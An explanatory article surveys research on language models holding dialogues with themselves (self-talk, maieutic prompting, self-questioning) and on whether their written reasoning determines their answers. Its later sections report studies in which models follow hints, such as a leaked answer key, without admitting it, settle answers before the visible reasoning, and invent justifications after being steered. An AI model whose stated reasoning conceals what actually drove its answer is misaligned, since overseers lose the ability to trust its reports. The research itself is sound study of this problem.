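# Self-dialogue in a single language model as a stand-in for deliberation

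## What self-dialogue is and why it is compared to deliberation

A language model is a computer system that continues text. In self-dialogue, one such model writes every turn of an exchange. It may write both the questions and the answers, write in turn as several people who disagree, or run as several copies that pass messages to one another. The result often looks like deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against before reaching a judgement. It is harder to say how close the resemblance is, because the same model writes both the objections and the replies.

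Suppose someone asks a model whether to repair a nine-year-old washing machine for £180 or buy a new one for £450, and tells it to answer first as a thrifty owner and then as a repair engineer. As the owner, the model writes that a repair saves £270. As the engineer, it writes that machines of this age often have worn drum bearings, and that a second breakdown would wipe out the saving. As the owner again, it proposes having the bearings checked before spending anything. As the engineer, it agrees, and it ends by advising the person to pay for the repair only if the bearings are sound. If two people had this exchange, we would say they had thought the matter over.

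### How a model writes and scores text

The model produces both the owner and the engineer by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The context is all the text so far, and for any context the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which, for simplicity, only four words could follow "So long and thanks for". "All" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one at random in proportion to its probability, which is called sampling. If it picks "all", that word joins the context and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" now the most likely at 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

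A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each possible token i a raw score uᵢ. The software divides the scores by the temperature τ and then converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At a temperature of 1, "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. This rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely. Always taking the most likely token removes chance, so the same context yields the same text every time. In self-dialogue, two copies of one model with identical contexts compute identical probabilities, so only random sampling can make their text differ. Any consistent difference between them has to come from their contexts, such as a role, an assigned position, or a different set of statements to read.

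Jurafsky and Martin explain that language models can answer questions because they learn from enormous amounts of text in which answers follow questions. An answer is therefore a probable continuation of a question. Models can presumably produce arguments for the same reason, since people have also written down a great many objections and replies.

The probabilities have a second use. Instead of letting the model write, a researcher can fix the candidate answers in advance and ask how probable the model finds each of them. To classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", one gives the model the sentence with a lead-in about its sentiment, then compares the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". For an answer a of several tokens, the probabilities multiply, and researchers usually add their logarithms instead:

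log P(a | context) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | context, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

Each added token lowers an answer's total probability, so raw scores favour short answers. A two-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25, while a four-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.6 scores 0.13, although each of its tokens is more probable. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare two corrections. One divides the logarithm of the answer's probability by its length in characters. The other subtracts the logarithm of the answer's probability without the question, which removes the advantage of phrases that are common anyway. Perplexity, a common measure in this literature, also corrects for length. It is the inverse of the geometric average of the token probabilities, so a low perplexity means a likely text. In the example,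 the short answer has a perplexity of 2 and the long one about 1.7, which reverses the ranking.

A researcher can measure the effect of a self-dialogue by scoring "repair" and "replace" right after the question, then inserting the exchange between owner and engineer and scoring the same two answers again. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same throughout, so any change in the scores comes from the inserted exchange.

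In principle, earlier text must influence later text, because each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own output. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed how strong this influence can be in *Contextual Drag*. They gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check these drafts before solving it themselves, and compared the results with attempts made without drafts. Accuracy mostly fell, often by 10 to 20%. On a set of hard competition problems, the accuracy of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18% after a single wrong draft, while GPT-5's barely changed. Labelling the draft as wrong did not eliminate the effect. In a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, the models' new expressions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than expressions written from scratch were.

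Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found something similar with a much simpler task. Their models kept a running total over many turns, looking up each number in a list. When the researchers planted wrong totals among a model's earlier answers, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. Models that reason in writing before each answer did not show this effect, although models of that kind did perform worse in *Contextual Drag*. The difference between the tasks may explain some of this discrepancy. A model can redo an addition from the list regardless of its earlier answers, but a hard problem requires an approach, and the wrong draft has already suggested one.

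In self-dialogue, the engineer's objection can affect the owner's reply only because earlier text influences later text. The same influence means that a careless opening line may steer everything that follows. A later turn may also show the influence of an earlier one even if nothing in the earlier turn was weighed.

### Deliberating alone and deliberating together

Deliberation can mean one person weighing reasons alone, such as whether to accept a repair quote, or a group weighing them together, as a jury does. Jurors notice different things and may want different things. A juror who used to be a nurse can spot a gap in the medical evidence that the other eleven missed, and she can hold out when they try to hurry her. Someone deliberating alone has to find the objections unaided, with no one to stop them from choosing weak ones. Joint deliberation may also give a decision some legitimacy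 among those who took part, which theories of public deliberation discuss and which has no counterpart in private thought.

Self-dialogue resembles a jury's deliberation in that named speakers take turns. But one system has to come up with every objection, so the process is closer to a person thinking alone. Evidence that it does what private reflection does would therefore leave open whether it can do anything that a group does.

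The idea that private thought is a conversation is very old. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates describes the thinking soul as "merely conversing with itself" (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921). He says it asks itself questions and answers them, affirms and denies, and has an opinion once it stops doubting and agrees with itself. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used a similar idea to explain how children develop. He held that talk between a child and a caregiver turns first into the child talking aloud to itself during a task and later into silent inner speech, according to *Inner Speech*, a review of the psychological research by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015). In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) cite the Russian theorist Mikhail Bakhtin for a related view, that human thought takes the form of an internalized conversation among several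 perspectives. These accounts make it less odd to look for deliberation in a text with only one author, but they don't show that every text in the form of a conversation records thinking. Also, in Vygotsky's account the voices first belonged to other people, who saw things differently from the child.

### Betz's claim and three tests for it

Gregor Betz connected the two senses of deliberation in *Natural-Language Multi-Agent Simulations of Argumentative Opinion Dynamics* (Betz, 2021). The paper studied how groups polarize by simulating a debate in which GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, stood in for every participant. In a closing paragraph on lessons for AI, Betz suggested reading the simulation "inside out", as a single agent that thinks a topic through by taking up one perspective after another, "hence mimicking a deliberation". Betz took this to suggest that language models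 are capable of "sensible self-talk", a term from earlier work for a model that asks itself questions and uses its own answers.

Betz claims only that the experiments "can be interpreted" as mimicking a deliberation, which is less than deliberating. A bolder claim would be that the exchange does for the model what weighing reasons does for a person, and so can stand in for deliberation. The transcript alone is not enough to decide between these claims, because it may be fluent either way. Three questions help, and the washing machine example will illustrate them.

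One question is whether the perspectives bring in different considerations, meaning facts or values that count for or against an option, as the worn bearings count against the repair. If the model had written, in the engineer's part, that money matters and new machines are expensive, the text would have had two speakers but only one consideration. *The ConDialInt Model*, a paper on inner speech, borrows from French linguistics a distinction between dialogal discourse, in which two speakers take part, and dialogic discourse, in which two points of view confront each other. Two speakers can talk without producing dialogic discourse, which a single speaker can produce alone. Names, job titles and tones of voice are therefore weak evidence of different considerations. Labels for conversational form are weak evidence too, though to a lesser degree. Kim and colleagues use a second language model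 to mark where a text poses and answers a question, shifts perspective, sets perspectives in conflict or reconciles them. These marks help readers find the relevant passages, but someone still has to check whether a shift of perspective brought in anything new.

The next question is whether later turns respond to the content of earlier ones. In the example they do, because the owner's second turn proposes a way to find out about the bearings. If the owner had only repeated that a repair saves £270, the dialogue would have contained both considerations without relating them. Influence alone does not show that a turn is responding to an earlier one, since the models in *Contextual Drag* kept imitating drafts that their instructions had told them were wrong. A fairer test is to change the earlier turn. If the engineer now objects that nobody makes spare parts for this machine any more, the reply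 should deal with spare parts, and a reply about bearings would show that it was not responding to the objection. An experimenter can also let each simulated participant see only its own turns. If the debate then runs much as before, the participants were probably not answering one another.

The last question is whether the exchange changes the answer. A model might settle on "repair" as soon as it reads the prompt, then write a lively debate that could only end there. Comparing the answers before and after the exchange can reveal some such cases, but it is too strict a test for a single decision, because a person who weighs an objection and keeps her view has still deliberated. A better test is whether different reasons would have led to a different answer, and checking this requires altering the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports such a test on ordinary written reasoning.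 The researchers took worked solutions that had reached the right answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. In about 45% of cases, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error, which suggests that the answer did not depend on that step as written. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. These shares vary considerably with the method of classification, and a simpler, rule-based method put the last group at 43%.

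Revising an answer does not necessarily improve it. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own solutions with its previous attempt in context, accuracy fell from round to round. Accuracy rose when they took a majority vote among separate attempts by the same model, each generated without the others in context.

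## A model that asks and answers its own questions

Self-talk began as a way to answer multiple-choice questions that depend on unstated knowledge. Someone who reads that Alice let Bob stand in front of her at a concert can infer that Alice is taller, because both presumably want to see the stage. Earlier systems often took such knowledge from a database. In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) instead tried to get it from a language model by having the model write questions about the situation and then answer them.

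### The self-talk procedure

The baseline involves no questions, only scoring. For each answer choice, the software joins the context, the question and that choice into one text, and a language model computes the text's cross-entropy:

CE(t₁ … tₙ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens. The result, or loss, is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, so a low loss means a likely text. The choice with the lowest loss becomes the answer.

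Self-talk adds a generated statement, called a clarification, to the text before scoring it. For each benchmark, the researchers wrote a set of question openings such as "What is the purpose of". They had noticed in trials that models were good at definitions and poor at causes and times. Given the context and an opening, the model completes the question five times, adding at most six tokens each time. At each step, it samples only from the most probable tokens, which together hold about 20% of the probability. One completed question might be "What is the purpose of the internship?"

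Every question opening has a matching answer opening, in this case "The purpose of the internship is to". The model reads the context, the question and the answer opening, then generates ten continuations of at most ten tokens each, with a looser sampling threshold of 50%. The answer opening and a continuation together form a clarification. A single question opening can therefore produce 50 clarifications, and the software discards the malformed ones. It also discards the questions, which were needed only to produce the answers.

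Each answer choice then keeps whichever clarification gives it the lowest loss:

score(aᵢ) = min over c of CE(textᵢ + c)

Here textᵢ is the text containing choice aᵢ, and c is a clarification. The model picks the choice with the lowest score. Because the average includes the clarification's own tokens, a bland, predictable clarification can get a better score than a more informative one with less probable wording.

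Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about which of two graduates, Brett and Ian, found a job less quickly. Suppose the context says Brett had an internship at college and Ian did not, so the right answer is Ian. The first clarification below comes from the paper, but the second and all the losses are invented.

| Text added | Loss for Brett (invented) | Loss for Ian (invented) |
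|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| "The purpose of the internship is to help people find jobs" | 2.95 | 2.80 |
| "The definition of a job is work that someone is paid for" | 2.88 | 2.91 |
| Lowest loss | 2.88 | 2.80 |

Without clarifications, the model picks Brett. Self-talk keeps the definition of a job as the clarification for Brett and the purpose of the internship as the one for Ian. The model then picks Ian, whose score of 2.80 is lower than Brett's 2.88. No step compares the two clarifications with each other.

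Self-talk can involve two models, one that writes the clarifications and another that scores the answers. The best setups used the same model for both jobs on only two of the six benchmarks.

### Results on six benchmarks

The table gives accuracies in per cent for the best setups in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*. The researchers chose these setups by their accuracy on development questions, so the test figures are the better guide where they exist. The last column is less selective. It averages the change in development accuracy over all the scoring models and gives the range of those averages across the eight language models that wrote clarifications.

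| Benchmark and subject | Development, baseline → self-talk | Test, baseline → self-talk | Average change in points (development) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA: causes and effects | 53.0 → 66.0 | not reported | +4.37 to +7.75 |
| CommonsenseQA: general concepts | 37.2 → 32.4 | 34.0 → 26.9 | −4.04 to −3.09 |
| MC-TACO: time and duration | 53.1 → 59.9 | 50.6 → 58.0 | +1.75 to +3.15 |
| Social IQa: motives and reactions | 41.1 → 46.2 | 41.1 → 43.9 | +1.66 to +2.24 |
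| PIQA: everyday physical tasks | 62.6 → 70.2 | 63.4 → 69.5 | +3.61 to +4.10 |
| WinoGrande: which person or thing a sentence means | 54.8 → 54.7 | 54.8 → 55.1 | −0.25 to +0.13 |

Scores rose on four benchmarks, barely changed on WinoGrande, and fell seven points on the CommonsenseQA test questions. The gains in the best setups look larger than the average gains partly because, on MC-TACO and Social IQa, the best self-talk setup used a larger scoring model than the best baseline did, which may explain some of the improvement. Even the good results were modest in absolute terms. On PIQA, for comparison, people scored 94.9% and a model trained on the task scored 77.1%.

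### Why the clarifications helped

When an answer improves after a relevant statement is added to the context, what the statement says may not be the reason. Shwartz and colleagues collected clarifications that had turned a wrong answer into a right one and asked crowdworkers to rate them. The sample covered every benchmark except COPA and included clarifications from external knowledge sources as well as from language models. The raters found most of them relevant and factually correct, but judged only 40% on average to be helpful for answering the question.

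The researchers suggest that the unhelpful ones can work through lexical cues, words that make the right answer more probable. Such words could also favour a wrong answer. In the Brett and Ian example, a useless sentence like "Brett is the name of a man who was looking for a job" might lower Brett's loss to 2.75 by repeating the name. The model would then choose Brett, although nothing had weakened the point about the internship.

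Another of their comparisons fits this explanation. In place of the models' clarifications, they used fragments of up to five words from a large collection of text, each joining a word from the question to a word from an answer choice. On MC-TACO and PIQA, these fragments raised average accuracy by 3.53 and 4.36 points, more than the clarifications from any of the eight language models. On CommonsenseQA, they lowered it by only 0.30 points, while the models' clarifications lowered it by at least three. A fragment can carry a real association between two things, so these results don't make knowledge irrelevant, but they suggest that much of the benefit on some tasks required neither a question nor a full sentence in reply.

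Clarifications that turned a right answer into a wrong one were mostly off topic, garbled, or relevant but insufficient. For a question about how to seat a baby in a restaurant, one model asked itself for the definition of "a good time". But about 12% of the harmful clarifications supported an answer that the researchers also considered correct. For example, a fragment about unrequited love led a model to say that people falling in love usually feel suffering, which counted as an error on the benchmark.

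So self-talk changes answers, but the process has little in common with deliberation. The procedure pairs each answer choice with the clarification that supports it best and ignores any that count against it. The model also writes each clarification without access to the answers to its other questions, so none can correct or qualify another. Shwartz and colleagues tried combining pairs of clarifications to support two steps of inference, with mixed results. They left for future work a dialogue in which the model generates each clarification in response to the previous ones.

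### Choosing which questions to ask

If irrelevant questions cause much of the trouble, better questions might fix it. Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Comprehension Based Question Answering using Bloom's Taxonomy*, borrowed a scheme that teachers use to rank comprehension skills, starting with remembering facts, understanding meanings and applying knowledge. In their motivating example, the language model GPT-3 called a mixture of cranberry and grape juice a deadly poison, even though it described each juice as safe. Working out what happens to the drinker (application) requires first establishing whether the mixture is poisonous (understanding). The researchers therefore predicted that the most useful clarifications would come from one level below the question.

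A co-author who had worked as a teacher assigned a level to each question opening, and two others confirmed the labels. The model then had to choose its clarifications from a single level. With GPT-Neo (2.7 billion parameters), the predicted level did best on CommonsenseQA, with 43.2% accuracy, against 38.0% for the level below and 42.3% for the level above. When the model used its own scores to choose from all levels, it reached 40.6%. The result is encouraging because ordinary self-talk had lowered accuracy on this benchmark, though some of the lower figures varied by several points between samples. The level made no difference on WinoGrande, and on Social IQa choosing from all levels did slightly better than using the predicted level.

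The smaller model, Distil-GPT2, showed a bigger effect on Social IQa, with 48.0% at the predicted level and about 44% at the others. But Sahu and colleagues counted only questions for which a model had produced a usable clarification at every level, and Distil-GPT2 did so for about 58 of 1,954, so a four-point difference amounts to two or three questions. This filtering and the removal of the option to use no clarification also make the results hard to compare with those of the original method. In any case, the teacher's labels affected only the selection of questions and did not make the answers interact.

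### Explaining why a claim is true and why it is false

*Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that relates the generated statements to one another. It was inspired by Socrates' practice of drawing out a person's beliefs and eliminating those that lead to contradictions. Jung, Welleck and colleagues had found GPT-3's explanations unreliable. The model would label as true both the statement that one comes before zero and the statement that it comes after.

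Maieutic prompting has the model complete "True, because" and "False, because" for a claim, so that it produces support for both answers before one is chosen. The software then tests each explanation by asking the model whether the explanation is true and whether its negation is true. If the model gives opposite labels, the explanation passes and that branch ends. Otherwise, the explanation becomes a new claim, and the model must explain why it is true and why it is false. The resulting tree has at most two levels and 18 explanations, and the software removes branches that never reach a passing explanation.

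Each explanation E at the end of a branch gets a weight for how firmly the model affirms it over its negation:

w(E) = [p(True | E) − p(True | not E)] / [p(True | E) + p(True | not E)]

Each link between an explanation and the claim above it also gets a weight. In the simplest version, the weight depends on how much more probable the explanation is after its own answer than after the opposite one. A standard algorithm then labels every statement true or false to maximize the total weight of the satisfied constraints.

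One of the paper's examples is the claim that Captain Kirk is part of *Star Wars*. The weights here are invented. The explanation for "False" is that Kirk is a character in *Star Trek*, with a weight of 0.9 for the statement and 0.8 for its link to "False". The explanation for "True" is that Kirk commands a starship, with 0.7 for the statement and 0.55 for its link to "True". Calling the claim true means giving up at least the 0.8 link, which leaves a total of at most 2.15. Calling it false means giving up only the 0.55 link, which leaves 2.40, so the algorithm picks "False". It can keep the statement that Kirk commands a starship and drop the inference that he is part of *Star Wars*, which self-talk had no way of doing.

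With GPT-3, the method raised development-set accuracy over ordinary prompting from 58.1% to 72.5% on Com2Sense, from 54.1% to 69.5% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 (a true-or-false benchmark, unlike the original CommonsenseQA) and from 60.3% to 85.2% on CREAK. Self-consistency, which draws several independent answers and takes the most common, reached 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5% respectively.

Jung and colleagues tested variations of their method on Com2Sense. When the model explained the original claim but not its own explanations, accuracy was 61.3%, no better than self-consistency. Accuracy reached the full 72.5% when the model also examined those explanations, and a third level added nothing. The number of explanations alone cannot account for the gain, since self-consistency used 20. These results are fairly good evidence that the gain came partly from the model using later text to examine earlier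 text.

However, the best version determined the links with a second model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies or contradicts another. Using GPT-3's own probabilities instead lowered accuracy to 65.6%. A separate algorithm also made the final decision, so GPT-3 never had to read the case for each side and reach a judgement. And the method handles only claims that are either true or false, whereas people often deliberate about what to do.

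### Self-questioning in 2025 and 2026

*Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks in Patent Understanding* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of asking questions from the effect of answering them. Models were given pairs of similar patents and asked whether they described the same invention. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered yes for about 70% of 5,000 pairs. The model was then asked to write six questions about each patent. Adding the questions alone to the prompt helped a little, and adding the model's own answers helped much more. Answers based on retrieved scientific papers helped most, but this further gain was smaller than the gain from the model's own answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it.

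The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the correct answer was always that the patents differed. Any text that made the model more likely to find differences would also have raised its score. Simple questions worked better, which agrees with the earlier work on definitions. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters made fewer errors with questions from a 1-billion-parameter model than with questions from much larger models, whose questions were less often about what something is.

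Instructions to ask questions first can hinder reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on 100 hard competition problems, of which it solved 69.8% unaided. An older prompt that made it first invent and solve a similar problem lowered this to 58.6%, and one that made it break the problem into smaller questions lowered it to 64.2%. In their own method, ARQ, the model uses separate steps to write an easier related question, solve it, and then attempt the original problem with both the question and its solution provided. ARQ reached 72.8%, compared with 70.0% for a majority vote among three attempts and 73.2% for repeated revision of a solution.

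The average gain was small, but the effects of individual questions varied widely. Hu and colleagues generated 20 questions per problem and found that many made success less likely, perhaps because they were misleading or the model had solved them wrongly. The best question for each problem raised the success rate by 13 points on average across three benchmarks, though picking it required knowing the right answers. Even the best of 20 random competition questions gave no improvement, so extra text alone was not enough. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to write better questions increased their average benefit from 0.6 to 3.1 points.

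With GPT-OSS-120B as the questioner, asking three questions in sequence gained another 3.9 points over asking one. The model's input for each new question includes the earlier questions, which brings the method closer to the dialogue that Shwartz and colleagues proposed. But the input leaves out the answers, so the model cannot follow up on them. *Socratic-MCTS* (2025) instead searches through possible sub-questions, each paired with an answer, to find a useful sequence. It is designed for models that handle images and have no special training in reasoning.

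Self-questioning is also used to train models. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a model only a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model wrote a problem as proposer, then attempted it four times as solver. The solver earned a reward for each attempt that matched the majority answer. The proposer earned one if some but not all of the attempts agreed, which suggests that the problem was suitably difficult. For programming, the proposer wrote tests that the solver's code had to pass. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on linear equations. However, rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format was enough to raise accuracy on the equations to 55.3%.

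Here the exchange trains the model, so it can reinforce errors that the two roles share. In one published sample, the solver divides 384 by 104, gets about 3.69, drops the decimals and finishes with 235 instead of roughly 235.69. If most of the attempts had ended in 235, the majority rule would have rewarded the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct such errors without outside guidance. *Socratic Students* (2025) studies a model that gets outside guidance by asking a stronger model up to five questions. The stronger model has instructions to clarify without giving away the answer. Its replies can contain information the first model lacks, but the exchange is no longer self-dialogue.

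## Thinking aloud and whether the written reasoning decides the answer

In self-talk, the researchers wrote the opening of every question and every answer. Betz, Richardson and Voigt (2021), in *Thinking Aloud*, constrained the model less. They had GPT-2 write a few sentences about a logic problem, added those sentences to the problem, and used the same model to score the possible answers. They called the added text an elaboration, because "thinking aloud" presumes a mind. Psychologists had found that children and adults often solve problems better when they talk them through, and *Thinking Aloud* tested whether this was also true of a language model.

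### The ChainRuler task

The researchers built a set of artificial problems called ChainRuler. Here is a condensed example: "Jill is green. Anyone green is loud. Anyone loud is guilty. Anyone empty is innocent." The model has to choose between "Jill is guilty", which follows from the first three statements, "Jill is not guilty" and "Jill is innocent". The last statement is a distractor. It introduces the word "innocent", but nothing suggests that Jill is empty.

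The problems varied in the length of the rule chain and the number of distractors. Some also required contraposition, which means reasoning backwards through a rule. For example, if anyone who is not generous is not loud, and Lily is loud, then Lily must be generous. The software drew distractors at random, so some happened to point to the right answer. Betz and colleagues therefore counted only the distractors that pointed elsewhere, and called this number the effective distraction.

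GPT-2 wrote six kinds of elaboration. The last column gives the published samples for Jill.

| Elaboration | How GPT-2 produced it | What it wrote about Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Continued an open question about which answer follows | A remark that guilty people are not innocent |
| Few-shot, conclusions | First read two sample solutions that list each conclusion in turn | Jill is green, so she is innocent |
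| Few-shot, rules | First read two samples that list the relevant rules in order | Both rules, correctly, and that Jill is guilty |
| Few-shot, rules and conclusions | First read two samples that alternate rules and conclusions | A misquoted second rule, and that Jill is innocent |
| Structured | Completed a sentence about Jill four times, independently | Jill is guilty, four times |
| Recursive | Completed such a sentence four times, with each result added to the context before the next | Jill is guilty, over and over |

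Two baselines tested whether adding just any text would help. One repeated a randomly chosen answer four times, and the other copied four random statements from the problem. Two other controls, called oracles because they used the solution, showed how much a good elaboration could help. One listed the correct intermediate conclusions. The other repeated the correct answer four times, which raised accuracy above 80%.

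### How the elaborations helped

Without an elaboration, GPT-2 favoured the answer whose key word appeared most often in the "then" parts of the rules, and apparently did not reason from the rules. Its performance stayed the same when the researchers replaced the "if" parts with unrelated or nonsensical statements. This approach helped when the distractors favoured the right answer, but when many of them favoured a wrong one, accuracy fell well below the 33% expected from guessing.

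Elaborations raised accuracy by up to 9 percentage points on problems where GPT-2 had scored worse than guessing, and by up to 6 points on some problems with slight distraction. They lowered accuracy where GPT-2's crude heuristic already worked. Recursive elaborations mostly did best on problems without contraposition, where they even beat the oracle that listed the intermediate conclusions. Few-shot elaborations did best on the hardest problems.

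The researchers also measured faithfulness, meaning how closely each elaboration matched the problem description in meaning. On problems without contraposition, accuracy was 24 points higher with the most faithful 7% of recursive elaborations than with no elaboration, and 16 points higher with the most faithful structured ones. The researchers sorted the elaborations by faithfulness afterwards, so these figures don't show that making an elaboration more faithful would produce the same gain. GPT-2 may have written its most faithful elaborations for problems it was already more likely to get right.

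The gains might have come from the elaboration leading GPT-2 to stop counting words, or from it giving GPT-2 better words to count. To find out which, Betz and colleagues defined a problem's total epistemic luck as the number of times the right answer's key word appears, without "not" before it, in the problem and the elaboration together. In Jill's problem, "guilty" appears once, and the structured elaboration adds four more occurrences, for a total of five.

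Without elaborations, the average probability of the right answer rose steadily with the number of times that answer appeared in the text, from 0.25 at zero occurrences to more than 0.8 at six. The relationship was much the same with elaborations, so GPT-2 was evidently still counting words. The elaborations helped by adding between 0.35 and 0.7 occurrences of the right answer on average. The researchers conclude that "the final prediction remains 'stupid'" and that all the reasoning happens when the model writes the context.

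This is a mixed result for self-dialogue. GPT-2 sometimes wrote a conclusion that followed from the rules but that its direct answers had not reflected. However, the last step did not use that conclusion as a reason, and repeating "Jill is innocent" four times would presumably have pushed the answer the other way just as well.

There was also little exchange within the elaborations. In the recursive method, GPT-2 could read each sentence before writing the next, so a second sentence could have built on the first. But roughly half of these elaborations repeated one sentence four times, and the repetitive ones helped less. Repetition was a good sign in structured elaborations, because GPT-2 wrote those sentences independently and four identical ones indicated that it was confident.

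### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Unlike GPT-2, current reasoning models are trained to reason in writing, and they may write pages before they answer. Researchers call this written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Thinking Aloud* uses the word in a different sense.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two studies from 2023 that introduced methods still used in later work. Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and paraphrased the written reasoning of Claude models, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks.

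Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a second language model judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The 41,832 runs produced 10,276 switches, and the trace acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

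How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. The rate was 79.4% for an illicitly obtained answer key and 53.9% for a Stanford professor's opinion. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for a statement that the model itself had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation. Of the six hints, that one is closest to self-dialogue, where a model reads a position it has already taken. If the result holds there, a later speaker may often agree with an earlier one while giving some other reason for agreeing.

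These percentages depend heavily on who or what judges the traces. A second procedure, which began by searching the traces for key phrases, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion. A trace can mention the professor without presenting the opinion as its reason.

The hint test also has critics. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? Chain-of-Thought Can Be Faithful without Hint Verbalization* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, someone who recommends a repair because it is cheaper may not mention that a neighbour recommended it first. If a trace leaves out a hint that influenced the answer, the written reasons may still have influenced it too.

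### Cutting the reasoning short

A more direct method is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and ask for an answer. If it already gives its eventual answer after a tenth of the text, the rest probably did not determine that answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) combined this with two other measurements on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. They also had another language model judge from the unfinished trace whether it had indicated an answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the network has already computed something that the text does not yet show.

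This happened often on MMLU, a set of exam questions that mostly test recall. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in the eventual answer did not change.

On another question, about the output of a line of Python, the trace first used the rules of Python 2, then corrected this to Python 3, as the question specified. The probe's prediction changed at about the same point. Such reversals were generally genuine. Traces in which the probe was confident throughout contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. However, the researchers could not establish a consistent order. Depending on the model and the questions,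 the written reversals tended to come before or after a shift in the probe's prediction.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which an answer becomes settled. They cut each trace after every sentence, added a phrase that forces an answer, and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

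i* = argmax over i of (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

In an invented example, the confidence is 0.30 before any reasoning and then 0.33, 0.92 and 0.94 after the first three sentences. The boundary is the second sentence, because it brings the largest increase. In real traces from GPT-OSS-20B on a set of maths problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to settle abruptly.

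The boundary came after 43 to 68% of the trace for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the benchmark, and after only 13 to 23% for Gemma 4 26B. Much of the remaining text consisted of doubts and rechecks that didn't change the answer. Before the boundary, GPT-OSS-20B often assigned some confidence to one or more other answers and then dropped them. Traces where this happened were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

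As a further check, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on hard competition problems. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and forced it to answer there, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. The comparison is a little uneven because the model could still read the intact first part in the second case. Forcing an answer also shows what the model would say if stopped, which may differ from what it would have concluded if it had continued.

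### Predicting the answer before the reasoning begins

Probes can also be applied before the model has written a word. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case that ends in "yes" than to a random one that ends in "no". Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and 0.993 for judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, but between 0.688 and 0.878 for logical deduction.

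The probe may predict an answer before the model has settled on it, by picking up features of the question that tend to go with a "yes". To test this, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. The answer changed in no more than 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead substituted reasoning that argued for the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers to questions about anachronisms. So the models did not need the reasoning to reach their answers, but contrary reasoning could change them.

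The researchers also shifted the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it was writing. This often changed the answer, and the model sometimes invented support for the new one. In one example, a model called a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible after writing that Messi is a basketball player.

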